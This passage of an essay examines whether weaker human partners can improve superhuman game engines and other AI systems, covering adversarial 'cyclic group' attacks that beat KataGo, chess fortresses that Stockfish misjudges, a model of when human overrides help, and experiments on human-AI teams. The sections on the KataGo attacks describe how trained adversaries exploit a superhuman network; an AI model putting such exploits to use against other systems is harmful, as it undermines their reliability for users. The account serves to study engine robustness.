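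*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found a related problem in Connect Four and Chomp, games simple enough for moves to be checked against perfect play. During self-play, a player sometimes won from a theoretically lost position, so the network learned from a misleading result. The paper warns against assuming that its findings apply to other games.

Most of the successful new attacks still used cyclic groups. One exception led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition kept it from recapturing. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

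Nobody appears to have published such a test on a network newer than May 2024, so it is unknown whether the KataGo versions of 2025 and 2026 could withstand a newly trained attacker. I would not assume they could, since every repaired network in these studies lost a substantial share of its games to such an attacker.

### A fortress in chess

In chess, a fortress is a position where the stronger side cannot break the weaker side's defence, however much material it has. An engine can search millions of continuations and still report a winning advantage, because the stronger side is far ahead in material at the end of each one, even though none of them makes progress.

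McShane gives an example from April 2025, when Stockfish played White against Leela Chess Zero. White had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Black's king and about to win another pawn. Stockfish evaluated the position as a practically certain win. On move 47 Leela captured on f5 with its queen, allowing a white pawn to take it. Leela then placed its bishop on f6, its king on f8 and its rook on e7, which left White's queen and rooks no way into Black's position.

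White made no progress over the next 32 moves. On move 83 it tried the only way to break through, a rook sacrifice on e5. The exchanges that followed removed White's two rooks and Black's remaining rook. White pushed a pawn to f7, one square from promotion, but Black still controlled every square where the queen could enter. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

McShane does not report whether a longer search would have corrected Stockfish's evaluation, but a similar game offers evidence. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another fortress that Leela built against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. A three-pawn advantage normally means a winning chance above 99%, but this game was also a draw.

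Search works on some blocked positions. Zahavy and colleagues tested Stockfish on variations of a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. In one, Black has a knight and two bishops against only pawns, but all three pieces are trapped behind Black's own pawns. Stockfish seemed to recognise this draw more easily, probably because there were few relevant moves to calculate. When the stronger side has many harmless moves, as in Leela's games, calculation alone may not be enough.

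### Noticing an error during a game

A person may be able to correct an engine's error and still not know when to intervene. Tseng and colleagues separate these abilities in their definition of a "human-robust" engine. They imagine an all-knowing observer who chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over. If the person can then do consistently and substantially better than the engine, the engine is not human-robust. KataGo fails this test because an amateur asked to move at the right moment could stop the attacks virtually every time.

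In a centaur team, KataGo's human partner would see an estimated 99% chance of winning and, to save the game, would have to reject the engine's advice before that estimate changed. In a sample of the attacker's wins, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average six to eight moves before the attacker captured its stones. A strong player who checked the safety of every group might notice the danger in time. But many players had studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before their attack.

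McShane writes that humans can readily see Leela's fortress. That is plausible once the pieces are in place, but by then White's human partner can only accept the draw. To improve White's result, the partner would have had to foresee the queen sacrifice and prevent it. Black's partner could have gained half a point by finding the sacrifice when the engine evaluated the position as lost.

People also miss fortresses. McShane shows a junior game from 1970 in which Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight. His opponent, Arshak Petrosian, took the queen immediately, and Hazai closed the position and drew. Later analysis found that Petrosian could have won by delaying the capture.

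### Recognising an error that another program has found

An error is easier to recognise when another program has already shown the better move. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) discusses two positions from AlphaZero's match against Stockfish 8 that the chess commentator Daniel King picked out because Stockfish had misjudged them. King could see AlphaZero's moves and the results of the games. Fuller had similar help in 2014 from Komodo, which was analysing the winning queen check that Günes then didn't play.

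A second engine can provide this help during a game. In April 2025, a centaur running both Stockfish and Leela could have seen that they disagreed, and a person who knew about fortresses could have judged which was right. Comparing engines is less useful against the Go attack, because people have also used cyclic groups to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

Another way to find errors is to check an engine against itself. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of chess positions that should be equivalent, such as a position and its mirror image, and found cases where they differed. At least one evaluation in each of these pairs must be wrong. But agreement doesn't prove that an evaluation is right, since an engine can make the same mistake in both positions.

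### Knowing which positions to distrust

People who know about cyclic groups can defend against these attacks with a simple rule. When a player's stones form a loop around enemy stones and the opponent is surrounding the loop, the player should capture the stones inside while it is still possible. Tseng and colleagues say that even novices can easily learn this defence. The later attacks varied the size and position of the loop and the stones inside it. These changes made little difference to people but were enough to beat the retrained networks. In the LessWrong discussion *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that attacks with different names are still attacks on cyclic groups.

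A much weaker human could therefore have helped KataGo through several rounds of repair. But the rule would not have stopped the attack in which KataGo gives away two stones. According to the research project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this attack is also hard for people to learn. Pelrine could study the weakness only after a program had found it, so the knowledge did not come from watching KataGo's ordinary games.

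Developers can also build such knowledge into the engine, so that a human partner no longer has to supply it. Go engines used to misread ladders, long chases across the board in which each side has only one sensible move. Wu gave KataGo a routine that calculates them. He has not found an equally reliable fix for cyclic groups.

Chess players have long known that engines can misjudge fortresses and blocked positions. But a player who knows this still has to judge each position correctly, as Naroditsky's games against Stockfish showed.

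### Opponents who look for errors

Cyclic groups are very uncommon in normal Go, so a human partner who watched for them would rarely be needed. The attacker, however, creates them deliberately. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the attacker lost and found that even in those it had built a cyclic group or was one stone short of completing one. A partner who knew to watch for cyclic groups could therefore decide most games against this attacker.

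The Go attacks, like Carlin's opening trap for Mission Control in 2007, work less well against an engine that plays differently. After Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker to beat the repaired KataGo, its success rate against the original version fell from 97.3% to 56%. Changing versions can therefore give some protection even if every version has its own weaknesses.

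## When a weaker partner can improve a stronger one

A person who plays much worse than an engine can still correct some of its mistakes. For example, an amateur could save KataGo's encircled stones. But they will also replace some good engine moves with worse ones, so the team plays better than the engine alone only if the corrections help more than the bad replacements hurt.

### The condition for overrides to help

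Let e be the chance that the engine's move is a mistake, h the chance that the human correctly replaces a mistake, and a the chance that the human replaces a good move with a worse one. In a share eh of all positions, the engine errs and the human corrects it. In a share (1 − e)a, the engine's move is good and the human spoils it. The share of overrides that help is therefore

eh / (eh + (1 − e)a)

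This leaves out overrides that replace one good move with another, or one mistake with an equally bad one, since they change nothing. If a correction gains as much as a spoiled move loses, the human improves the team when the share is above one half. That happens when

e > a / (a + h)

Take an invented player who corrects 60% of the engine's mistakes (h = 0.6) and spoils 5% of its good moves (a = 0.05). Over 1,000 moves, this player would have the following effect on three engines of different strength:

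| Engine's mistake rate | Mistakes corrected | Good moves spoiled | Overrides that help | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 57% | +15 |
| 7.7% | 46 | 46 | 50% | 0 |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 20% | −37 |

The player is equally good in all three rows. As the engine improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more good moves to spoil, so the same habits that improved the weakest engine's play make the strongest engine's play worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe this effect when they call human intervention an "asymmetric error channel" once the engine is far ahead.

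With the strongest engine, a player who corrected all 20 mistakes would still spoil 49 good moves, so getting better at finding mistakes would not be enough. To break even while correcting 60% of the mistakes, the player could spoil no more than 1.2% of the good moves. If the engine made only one mistake in 1,000 moves, the player could spoil only about one good move in 1,700.

In practice, h and a would probably change too. Developers tend to remove the mistakes that are easiest to find, so the remaining ones may be harder for a person to correct. A player who comes to trust the engine may also override it less often, which lowers both h and a. If both fall by half, the player does half as much harm, but the share of overrides that help stays the same.

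A single mistake rate also hides differences between positions. Suppose that ten of the strongest engine's 20 mistakes occur in 20 blocked positions that the player can recognise. If the player overrode the engine only in those positions, they would correct six of the ten mistakes and spoil half a good move on average, so 92% of these overrides would help. Someone who knows where an engine errs can therefore improve its play without being a strong player, provided they leave its other moves alone.

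### When gains and losses differ

Corrections and spoiled moves rarely have equal consequences. If a correction gains G on average and a spoiled move loses L, overriding pays when ehG is greater than (1 − e)aL. The share of overrides that help must then exceed

L / (L + G)

Suppose the engine's rare mistakes lose whole games, while the human's worse moves usually do little damage, so that G is five times L. The threshold then falls to 17%. The invented player now improves even the engine that errs 2% of the time, because 12 corrections worth 5 each outweigh 49 losses of 1 each.

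In a sharp attack, a bad override can lose more than a good one gains, because the engine's choice may be the only move that works and a natural-looking alternative loses a piece. If a spoiled move loses twice as much as a correction gains, the share of overrides that must help rises to 67%. The player then harms even the engine with a 10% mistake rate, since only 57% of the overrides help.

During a game, nobody can calculate these amounts reliably. Players often override the engine because its evaluation looks wrong to them, so they can't rely on that evaluation to measure what the override loses. In many drawn positions, such as those common in correspondence chess, the amounts are zero because the engine's move and the player's move both lead to a draw.

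### What the weaker partner has to know

To correct an engine, a person needs information that the engine lacks or does not use properly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out how much a person's information is worth when some of it overlaps with the machine's. Their model, though not about games, shows a second way a useful human can become harmful as a machine improves.

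In the model, a human and a machine estimate the same unknown quantity. There are many independent clues of equal value, and each partner averages the clues it has. The overlap λ is the share of the machine's clues that the human also has. If the machine improves by collecting more clues at random from a fixed pool, λ stays roughly constant, but the machine gradually acquires the clues that only the human had. With λ = 0.1, a machine with five times as many clues as the human has half of the human's clues, and a machine with ten times as many has all of them.

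A human who combined the two estimates perfectly could never make the result worse. But Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people treat two sources as independent even when both rely on the same evidence, an error called correlation neglect. A chess player makes this error by learning an opening idea from an engine and later treating the engine's approval of that idea as a second opinion.

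The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case with λ = 0.1 and no earlier information about the quantity. The figures are expected squared errors, scaled so that the human alone has an error of 1.

| Machine's clues for each human clue | Machine alone | Team that combines perfectly | Team that ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.377 | 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
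| 8 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.107 |

At first the human reduces the machine's error by about a quarter, even when ignoring the overlap. By the third row, the human still knows something the machine doesn't, but gives shared clues too much weight and makes the estimate worse. In the last row, the human has nothing to add. With these numbers, the human goes from helping to hurting when the machine has about six times as many clues as the human.

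Amin and colleagues conclude that a machine working alone will eventually beat the team if the machine keeps improving and people's use of it does not. When the overlap is large, the team is never the best choice. These results would change if people learned to allow for the overlap or focused on things the machine cannot observe. In chess and Go, however, both partners see the whole board, so the human can contribute only a different way of judging the position, and players who study with engines may lose some of that difference.

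The model also gives every clue the same value, so it does not fit positions where one fact, such as the existence of a fortress, decides the result.

### An experiment with a human-like player and an engine

In a real centaur team, the same person suggests moves and decides when to follow the engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment used separate programs for these two jobs. The human-like Maia and the engine Leela suggested moves, and a manager program chose which move to play when the two disagreed.

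Neither Maia nor Leela searched ahead. The first experiment used a Leela network slightly weaker than Maia, and therefore far from superhuman. To show synergy, a team had to do better than Maia did alone. The opponent was Stockfish 11, searching only one ply deep.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game | Elo difference from Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
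| Team with an expert manager | 0.4775 to 0.501 | +55 to +71 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Team with an approximate oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

The last column shows the result of applying the rating formula to the scores. The researchers also tried choosing between the two moves at random, which gave a score between those of Maia and Leela. Mixing two players with different styles therefore did not help by itself.

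The expert manager was Stockfish 14, and its range of scores covers search depths from 1 to 15 plies. It evaluated moves as if strong play would follow, so it might choose a sacrifice that works only if the next ten moves are exact, even though Maia and Leela would probably not find those moves.

The trained manager did not have this problem because it learned from what the team actually did next. From each recorded position in which Maia and Leela disagreed, the researchers played the game to the end twice, once starting with Maia's move and once with Leela's, with the current manager choosing between the partners' moves after that. They used the results to train the next manager and repeated the process. Since the manager was not given the two proposed moves, it had to learn which partner to choose in each kind of position.

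### What the trained manager learned

Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for rules that a centaur player could follow, such as trusting the human in blocked positions, by comparing the positions in which the manager chose each partner. The manager tended to choose Maia later in the game, after about 50 plies on average compared with 39 for Leela, and when the opponent had less material and fewer legal moves. But the two sets of positions overlapped heavily on all 15 features they measured, and no single feature explained the choice.

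They then trained a second network to imitate the manager using only these features. As manager, it scored 0.47, still clearly better than Maia alone. A simpler model that added up weighted features chose the same partner every time. Some of the manager's knowledge can therefore be expressed in ordinary chess terms, but only in complicated combinations that a person could not easily apply during a game.

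In a 1982 test, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional questions, especially those involving pawns, but Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that traditional strategic concepts no longer explain where each partner is better. Their evidence comes from one pair of programs of similar strength, so it does not rule out simple rules for other engines, such as the rule for defending against KataGo's attackers.

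Shoresh and Loewenstein also found that the manager's network gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had taught it how pieces move. It gave no special weight to the moves that Maia or Leela would choose. The researchers infer that a manager needs some knowledge of chess but need not be stronger than the partners.

### What happened when the gap grew

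The researchers next paired the same version of Maia with three increasingly strong versions of Leela. They also strengthened the opponent, using Stockfish 14 at search depths of 4, 7 and 10 plies, so that Leela alone always scored close to 0.5. Maia, the human-like player, was now the weaker partner, so the team had to score higher than Leela did alone to achieve synergy.

The two practical managers improved on the stronger partner only when the gap in strength was smallest. At that gap the expert did better than the trained manager, although the trained manager had done better with evenly matched partners. The approximate oracle achieved considerable synergy at every gap.

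The oracle rarely chose moves from Maia, the weaker partner, and the researchers take this to mean that Maia helped in a small number of important decisions. This would also explain why the trained manager failed. If almost every training example favours Leela, the manager can do well by always choosing Leela, and it has few examples from which to learn the exceptions.

In the override condition, e falls as Leela becomes stronger, so a manager with the same rate of false alarms replaces more of Leela's good moves for every mistake it corrects. The oracle avoids most false alarms because it can check each override before making it.

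### Why the oracle is not a realistic target

When Maia and Leela proposed different moves, the approximate oracle tried both. It continued each game to the end, with the stronger partner choosing the team's later moves and the actual opponent program replying. It then returned to the original position and chose the move that had led to the better result.

The oracle could choose an objectively worse move because this version of Stockfish was going to answer it badly. The same move might lose against another opponent. A human partner cannot choose moves this way, because a human doesn't know in advance how the opponent will reply.

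Foresight would help even if neither partner had any special knowledge. Suppose the team has a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing whichever partner's move it plays, and the two results are independent. A manager who can see both results in advance will find at least one win 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The oracle gets this kind of choice at every disagreement. Testing it with two similar engines would show how much of its score came from foresight and variety, and how much from Maia's human style.

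Shoresh and Loewenstein's true oracle would examine every sequence of later choices between the partners. That would take too much computation, so the approximate version follows only one continuation from each move. Its result of 0.799 is therefore a lower limit on what perfect foresight could achieve with these partners against this opponent.

### What a fixed imitation of a human leaves out

Maia is also a limited substitute for a person. It matches human players' moves just over half the time, though this is more often than other engines do. The researchers checked whether it kept its human style in the unusual positions that a mixed team reaches. Compared with Leela, it favored captures, checks and castling, as people tend to, but it did not share people's tendency to overlook backward moves.

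The version of Maia they used stayed at a rating of about 1900 throughout and could not learn from Leela, discover its weaknesses or improve as the games went on. A grandmaster would suggest better moves and might still help at gaps in strength where Maia did not. But a human player may get tired or argue with a teammate, and would sometimes be less consistent than a fixed network.

Maia also did little of what centaur players say they do. It suggested one move without calculating, while a person can enter a promising line, have the engine search from there and change their mind. The manager, not Maia, decided when to override Leela. The experiment shows that a team can gain from choosing well between two independent suggestions, but it does not measure how well a real person would choose or how much joint analysis would add.

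### People who had to correct an AI

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports a similar difficulty with real people and an AI system outside chess. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the items. People were right on another 8.9%, or about 29% of the items the AI got wrong, so a manager that always knew whom to believe would have scored 77.8%.

The basic method of combining their answers reached only 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. The method used the AI's confidence to decide when to rely on people, but the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. KataGo had a similar problem in Go, where its confidence against its attackers was misplaced.

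Xu and colleagues also tested showing people the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7% on the same items. But the improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. They did not become good at rejecting wrong ones, so there is little sign that they improved on the AI's judgement.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors became more similar to the AI's when it assisted them. A partner who makes the same mistakes cannot correct them, so it may be better for people to form their own answer before they see the AI's.

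### Substitution and complementarity

Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that stronger engines affected human partners in two ways. Under substitution, the engine takes over something the human used to do, so skill at it no longer helps the team. Under complementarity, the engine makes another human skill more valuable, such as choosing and configuring engines. They suggest that both happened in centaur chess, and that the useful human contribution moved from choosing moves to managing the programs.

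For *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023), Krakowski, Luger and Raisch collected games from the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017 and identified 112 participants who belonged to FIDE. They then compared these participants' results in three kinds of game. In conventional games neither player had an engine, in centaur games both sides had a human and an engine, and in engine games the programs played alone after people had chosen and configured them.

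In 4,929 conventional games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In 905 centaur games, a higher human rating did not make winning more likely and only slightly reduced the risk of losing. In 122 engine games, it had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that engines substituted for human chess skill among these players, but their average rating was only a little above 1800, so the result may not apply to grandmasters.

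The engine's rating did not predict results either. Krakowski and colleagues think this is because strong engines are free or cheap, so an advantage in software does not last.

A player's previous record in centaur games did predict results. Players whose record was one standard deviation better were about 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. Players who had used a wider variety of engines also lost less often. Neither chess ratings nor the number of centaur games played explained this, so the researchers concluded that working with engines is a separate skill. They found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their data, and ten of those 12 had studied computing or data science.

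A player's previous record in engine games appeared to reduce the risk of losing such games, but this evidence is weaker. The effect was no longer statistically significant in the 74 games with available engine ratings, which the researchers attribute to the smaller sample.

A good record may also reflect things other than skill at working with engines. The study controlled for the engine's rating in some tests, but its listed controls don't include the number or speed of the computers. A player who always had better hardware would also have had better past results.

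### Why the tournament study does not show synergy

In centaur games, the same players made serious errors at only 16% of their unaided rate. This is strong evidence that playing with an engine improved their play. But every opponent in the centaur games was also a human paired with an engine, so the results cannot show whether the humans improved the engines' play.

The override condition shows how players can differ in skill without any synergy. Suppose two players use an engine that errs in 2% of positions, and each corrects 12 of its mistakes over 1,000 moves. The first player also replaces 49 good moves with mistakes, and the second replaces 20. The second player would tend to beat the first, and their past results would predict this. Yet both would do better if they played the engine's first choice every time.

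Krakowski and colleagues show that some people are better centaurs than others, and that the better ones cannot be identified by their chess ratings. They do not show that the best centaurs were better than an engine alone. They also do not show that chess knowledge is useless to a centaur, because almost everyone in their sample played well enough to have an official rating. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager acquired some chess knowledge without being given any.

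Testing the claim that the human role has moved to choosing and configuring engines requires comparing the configured engine with the same engine on default settings and equal hardware. The tournament study does not make this comparison, and the researchers found no published account of how people added value in engine tournaments. Even if configuration helps, the engine can use saved settings, such as an opening book, without the person present during the game.

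## What people have concluded about other decisions, 2013 to 2026

### Cowen's case for teams

In his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people who worked well with intelligent machines would prosper even if they were not the leading experts in their field. Freestyle chess teams were one of his main examples. Kenneth Regan's rankings put these teams ahead of engines in how often they found the best move, though not in average error. Regan notes in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* that Cowen saw similar figures while writing the book.

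Cowen also thought that people would keep a role because the world is messier than a chessboard. A participant in the discussion *computers are good at chess mostly* (2013) illustrated this with a chess robot. A hobbyist can build a robot that moves the pieces on the board it was designed for, but it still fails with an unfamiliar board and pieces, which a person can use without trouble. People therefore standardise the environment where they can, let machines work there, and do the rest themselves. If that is right, making a job more regular can shrink the human share of it even if the machines don't improve.

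By November 2013 Cowen was unsure whether people still helped programs even in chess. In a blog post quoted in *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), he wrote that the best human-computer teams had been better than programs at 90 minutes per game around 2008, but that "2013 or 2014 may be another story". People had added nothing at 30 or 60 seconds per game for some time, but some commentators thought they still helped at a day per move.

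### Gwern's objection and the reply to it

The essayist Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics, thought Cowen and Kasparov had been irresponsible. In a Reddit comment, he wrote that the centaur era had lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go, and called these "not very comforting precedents". People often credit him with the claim that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. That wording comes from the title avturchin (2018) gave the comment when quoting it in *Gwern about centaurs*, and the comment itself contains no such forecast.

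He argued that nothing about the engines of 2005 suggested they would stop improving, so there was no reason to expect a team slightly better than those engines to stay better than their successors. He added that the era would have been even shorter if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue.

A reader called norswap replied that one cannot generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. About three years later, Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from such games either, "back when the generalization was one they liked". Gwern's complaint about consistency is fair, but it does not answer norswap's objection. If chess is a poor guide to other work, it is not evidence either way about whether teams will last there. Kasparov seems to have accepted part of the objection. In Conversations with Tyler's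 *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)*, he told Cowen that any game offers only "a very limited area of human intelligence".

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, two researchers who write about the risks of AI, proposed in 2023 that each field has its own AI transition rather than all fields sharing one. In their account, people are better than machines at first, then mixed teams beat both, and finally the machine does about as well alone as with a human partner. Chess could have finished this sequence while programming was in the middle of it and company strategy had hardly begun.

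A field has for practical purposes reached their last stage if a person still adds a little to an engine but the same money spent on processors would add more. Defining this stage is easier than telling whether chess has reached it, because nobody appears to have tested a human-engine team against a better-equipped engine since 2017.

### How long the chess period lasted

Estimates of how long the centaur period in chess lasted vary. Gwern puts it at "barely a decade", while *Nothing to Check*, a venture investor's essay, puts it at roughly twenty years. Both describe the same tournaments but define the period's beginning and end differently.

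| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First PAL/CSS tournament, May 2005 | Last PAL/CSS tournament, April 2008 | 3 years |
| ZackS wins against a field that includes unaided engines, June 2005 | Last tournament with a measured centaur lead, April 2014 | 9 years |
| Kasparov plays Topalov in León, June 1998 | Last PAL/CSS tournament, April 2008 | 10 years |
| Engines overtake the best humans, about 2006 | First large tournament with no centaur lead, spring 2017 | 11 years |
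| León match, June 1998 | The same tournament, spring 2017 | 19 years |
| León match, June 1998 | No end yet, because a player with an engine still beats the same player without one | 28 years so far |

The 28-year period is one of augmentation, in which a human with an engine plays better than a human alone, and it may never end. A 1998 start is hard to defend for synergy, in which the pair also plays better than the engine alone, because no unaided engine played in León. It also would not have been surprising in 1998 if a world champion with a program had beaten the program.

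It is also unclear when the period ended. The centaurs' lead in 2014 may have been luck, so a strict reader could end the period in 2008. But the 2017 results don't rule out a lead of a few points among the most skilled centaurs. The large tournaments stopped after that, so there are no later measurements.

The evidence therefore best supports a period of synergy lasting about nine to twelve years, from the middle of 2005 to between 2014 and 2017. This is close to Gwern's figure. *Nothing to Check* reaches twenty years only by counting from the León match to AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish in December 2017, which involved no human team. The essay also describes the pairing as "the one to beat" for two decades, although an engine playing alone won the main tournament of a freestyle event in 2006.

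### Whether Go had a comparable period

Go has never had a tournament series in which teams of professionals and engines played against engines alone. The closest event was an exhibition game in May 2017, when DeepMind paired the professionals Gu Li and Lian Xiao with a copy of AlphaGo each. Each professional alternated moves with his AlphaGo, so he could not choose all of his side's moves, and neither side was AlphaGo playing alone.

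Gwern's estimate that a human partner could have helped AlphaGo for "a year at best" is a guess, because nobody played such games. He reasoned that a player like Lee Sedol might have noticed the kind of misjudgement that led to AlphaGo's one loss in March 2016. He thought any human partner would have been a liability to the stronger version that played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

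A rough calculation suggests why human-machine teams would have had so little time to outplay the machines in Go. Suppose a team can beat its machine only while the machine's rating is within, say, 200 points of the best human's, above or below. On the Swedish list, the best chess engine gained 160 points between 2002 and 2006, or 40 a year, and would need ten years to cross that 400-point band. Go programs rose from about 2000 to above 5000 in roughly two years, or about 1,500 points a year, so they would have crossed it in about three months.

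The 200-point width is arbitrary and probably too narrow, since chess centaurs still seemed to be slightly ahead in 2014, well after engines had surpassed the best humans. But a wider band would lengthen both periods by the same proportion, so the one in Go would still be nearly forty times shorter. The ratio is only rough, because the two rating scales differ and Go programs did not improve steadily. Still, it suggests that the speed of the machine's progress matters more than the number of years chess took.

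*Nothing to Check* instead argues that the period lasts as long as people can spell out and check the machine's work. Chess players can say why a move is good, whereas Go players often rely on intuition they can't justify. The attacks on KataGo count against this explanation. Years after the program had become superhuman, it made errors with encircled groups that an amateur could see and explain. People could check that part of its play but rarely had a reason to. An explanation based on speed also needs fewer assumptions about how chess and Go players think.

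### What experiments outside games have found

Games provide two cases, but a much larger body of evidence comes from experiments in which people, AI systems and combinations of the two performed the same task. For the 2024 preprint of their review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported results for all three. These papers contained 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 comparisons. The tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying images.

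The table gives the average difference between the team and whichever partner did better alone, in standard deviations.

| Comparisons included | Team minus better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

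The result most relevant to chess is the contrast between tasks where the human is stronger and tasks where the AI is. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with one research group's experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from how well people could tell when to believe it.

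In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, as in centaur chess, and the override condition predicts the same reversal. But the experiments compared different tasks at about the same time, rather than following one task over the years as its AI improved. The reversal is therefore consistent with a period of joint work that ends, but the experiments did not measure such a period.

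Chess also departs from the pattern. Throughout the freestyle years, engines were stronger than the people who guided them, many of whom were amateurs. Going by the experiments' average, such teams should have lost clearly to the engine alone, but they kept level with it, or slightly ahead, until at least 2014. The experiments' results also varied greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute almost 98% of that variation to real differences between the experiments and the rest to sampling error.

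### Later challenges and an update

Experience may explain why centaurs did better than the people in the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues went back to the same 74 papers to see whether participants had any chance to learn (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2025). In the typical study, participants made 30 decisions in a single session, without practice and without being told whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with that feedback. Zackary Stephen, by comparison, had played more than 10,000 engine games before he won the first freestyle tournament.

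Teams that received feedback averaged 0.12 standard deviations above the better partner, while teams that didn't averaged 0.17 below. The intervals around both figures include zero, so this is weak evidence that feedback helps. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its suggestions. Those teams averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer as easily as a right one, and feedback lets them find out which explanations to trust.

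None of the 74 papers randomly assigned feedback, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that recorded every decision. When useful signals were available, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. That brings a team's score closer to the AI's, but to exceed it, people would also have to learn when not to follow the AI.

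Another challenge, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, is that the review found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer teams may have worked better, or the smaller set of studies may have been too imprecise to show the loss.

The automated update by Vaccaro and colleagues favours the second reading, since its average loss of 0.35 standard deviations was slightly larger. Excluding experiments with extreme results reduced the loss to 0.20. The update tests new data, but it is not an independent replication because the same researchers ran both analyses. Evidence for synergy is also still limited, because only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 compared the team with unaided people. Most researchers who study such teams therefore cannot tell whether the AI would have done better alone.

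In the update, teams did better relative to their stronger partner when people and AI handled separate parts of the task, which supports the way the best freestyle teams worked. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had divided the work in advance, too few to establish anything. The newer result may be due to chance, because it is one of many comparisons and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for that.

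*Confirmation bias* cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even with examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The study directly tests an argument often made by people who expect humans to remain useful, that humans will handle the unusual cases. Three tasks don't settle the matter, but the results show that cases unfamiliar to the AI are not necessarily any easier for a person.

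AI's ability is also more uneven in other work than in chess. A modern engine is better than its human partner in almost every position, but an AI model may be very good at one task and poor at a similar one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study of consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023). On tasks the AI could do well, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task just beyond its ability, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly. Using the AI made these consultants do worse than they would have alone, which is hard to imagine with a chess engine.

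### The "centaur phase" in software

In early 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the chess term to programming. "We're already in our centaur phase for software," he said on the *New York Times* podcast *Interesting Times* (quoted in *Nothing to Check*), and he warned that it "may be very brief". Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) took "very brief" to mean perhaps a few years. The idea is that an engineer with an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, can now do better than either alone.

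Amodei had sounded more impatient in January. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) reports that he said in Davos that models could do "most, maybe all" of engineers' work within six to twelve months. He mentioned engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote code and only edited what the model had written, which made them centaurs. To know how long the centaur phase will last, one would have to measure how much, if at all, their editing improved the code.

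In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If all the tasks that needed intervention would have failed without it, the agents alone would have had fewer than half as many successes.

OpenAI measured its own agents on its own work, and the figure leaves out tasks that failed despite human help. Some interventions may have been unnecessary. In others, the engineer may have been explaining what they wanted rather than correcting a mistake. Chess engines don't need that kind of help, because their goal is always to win.

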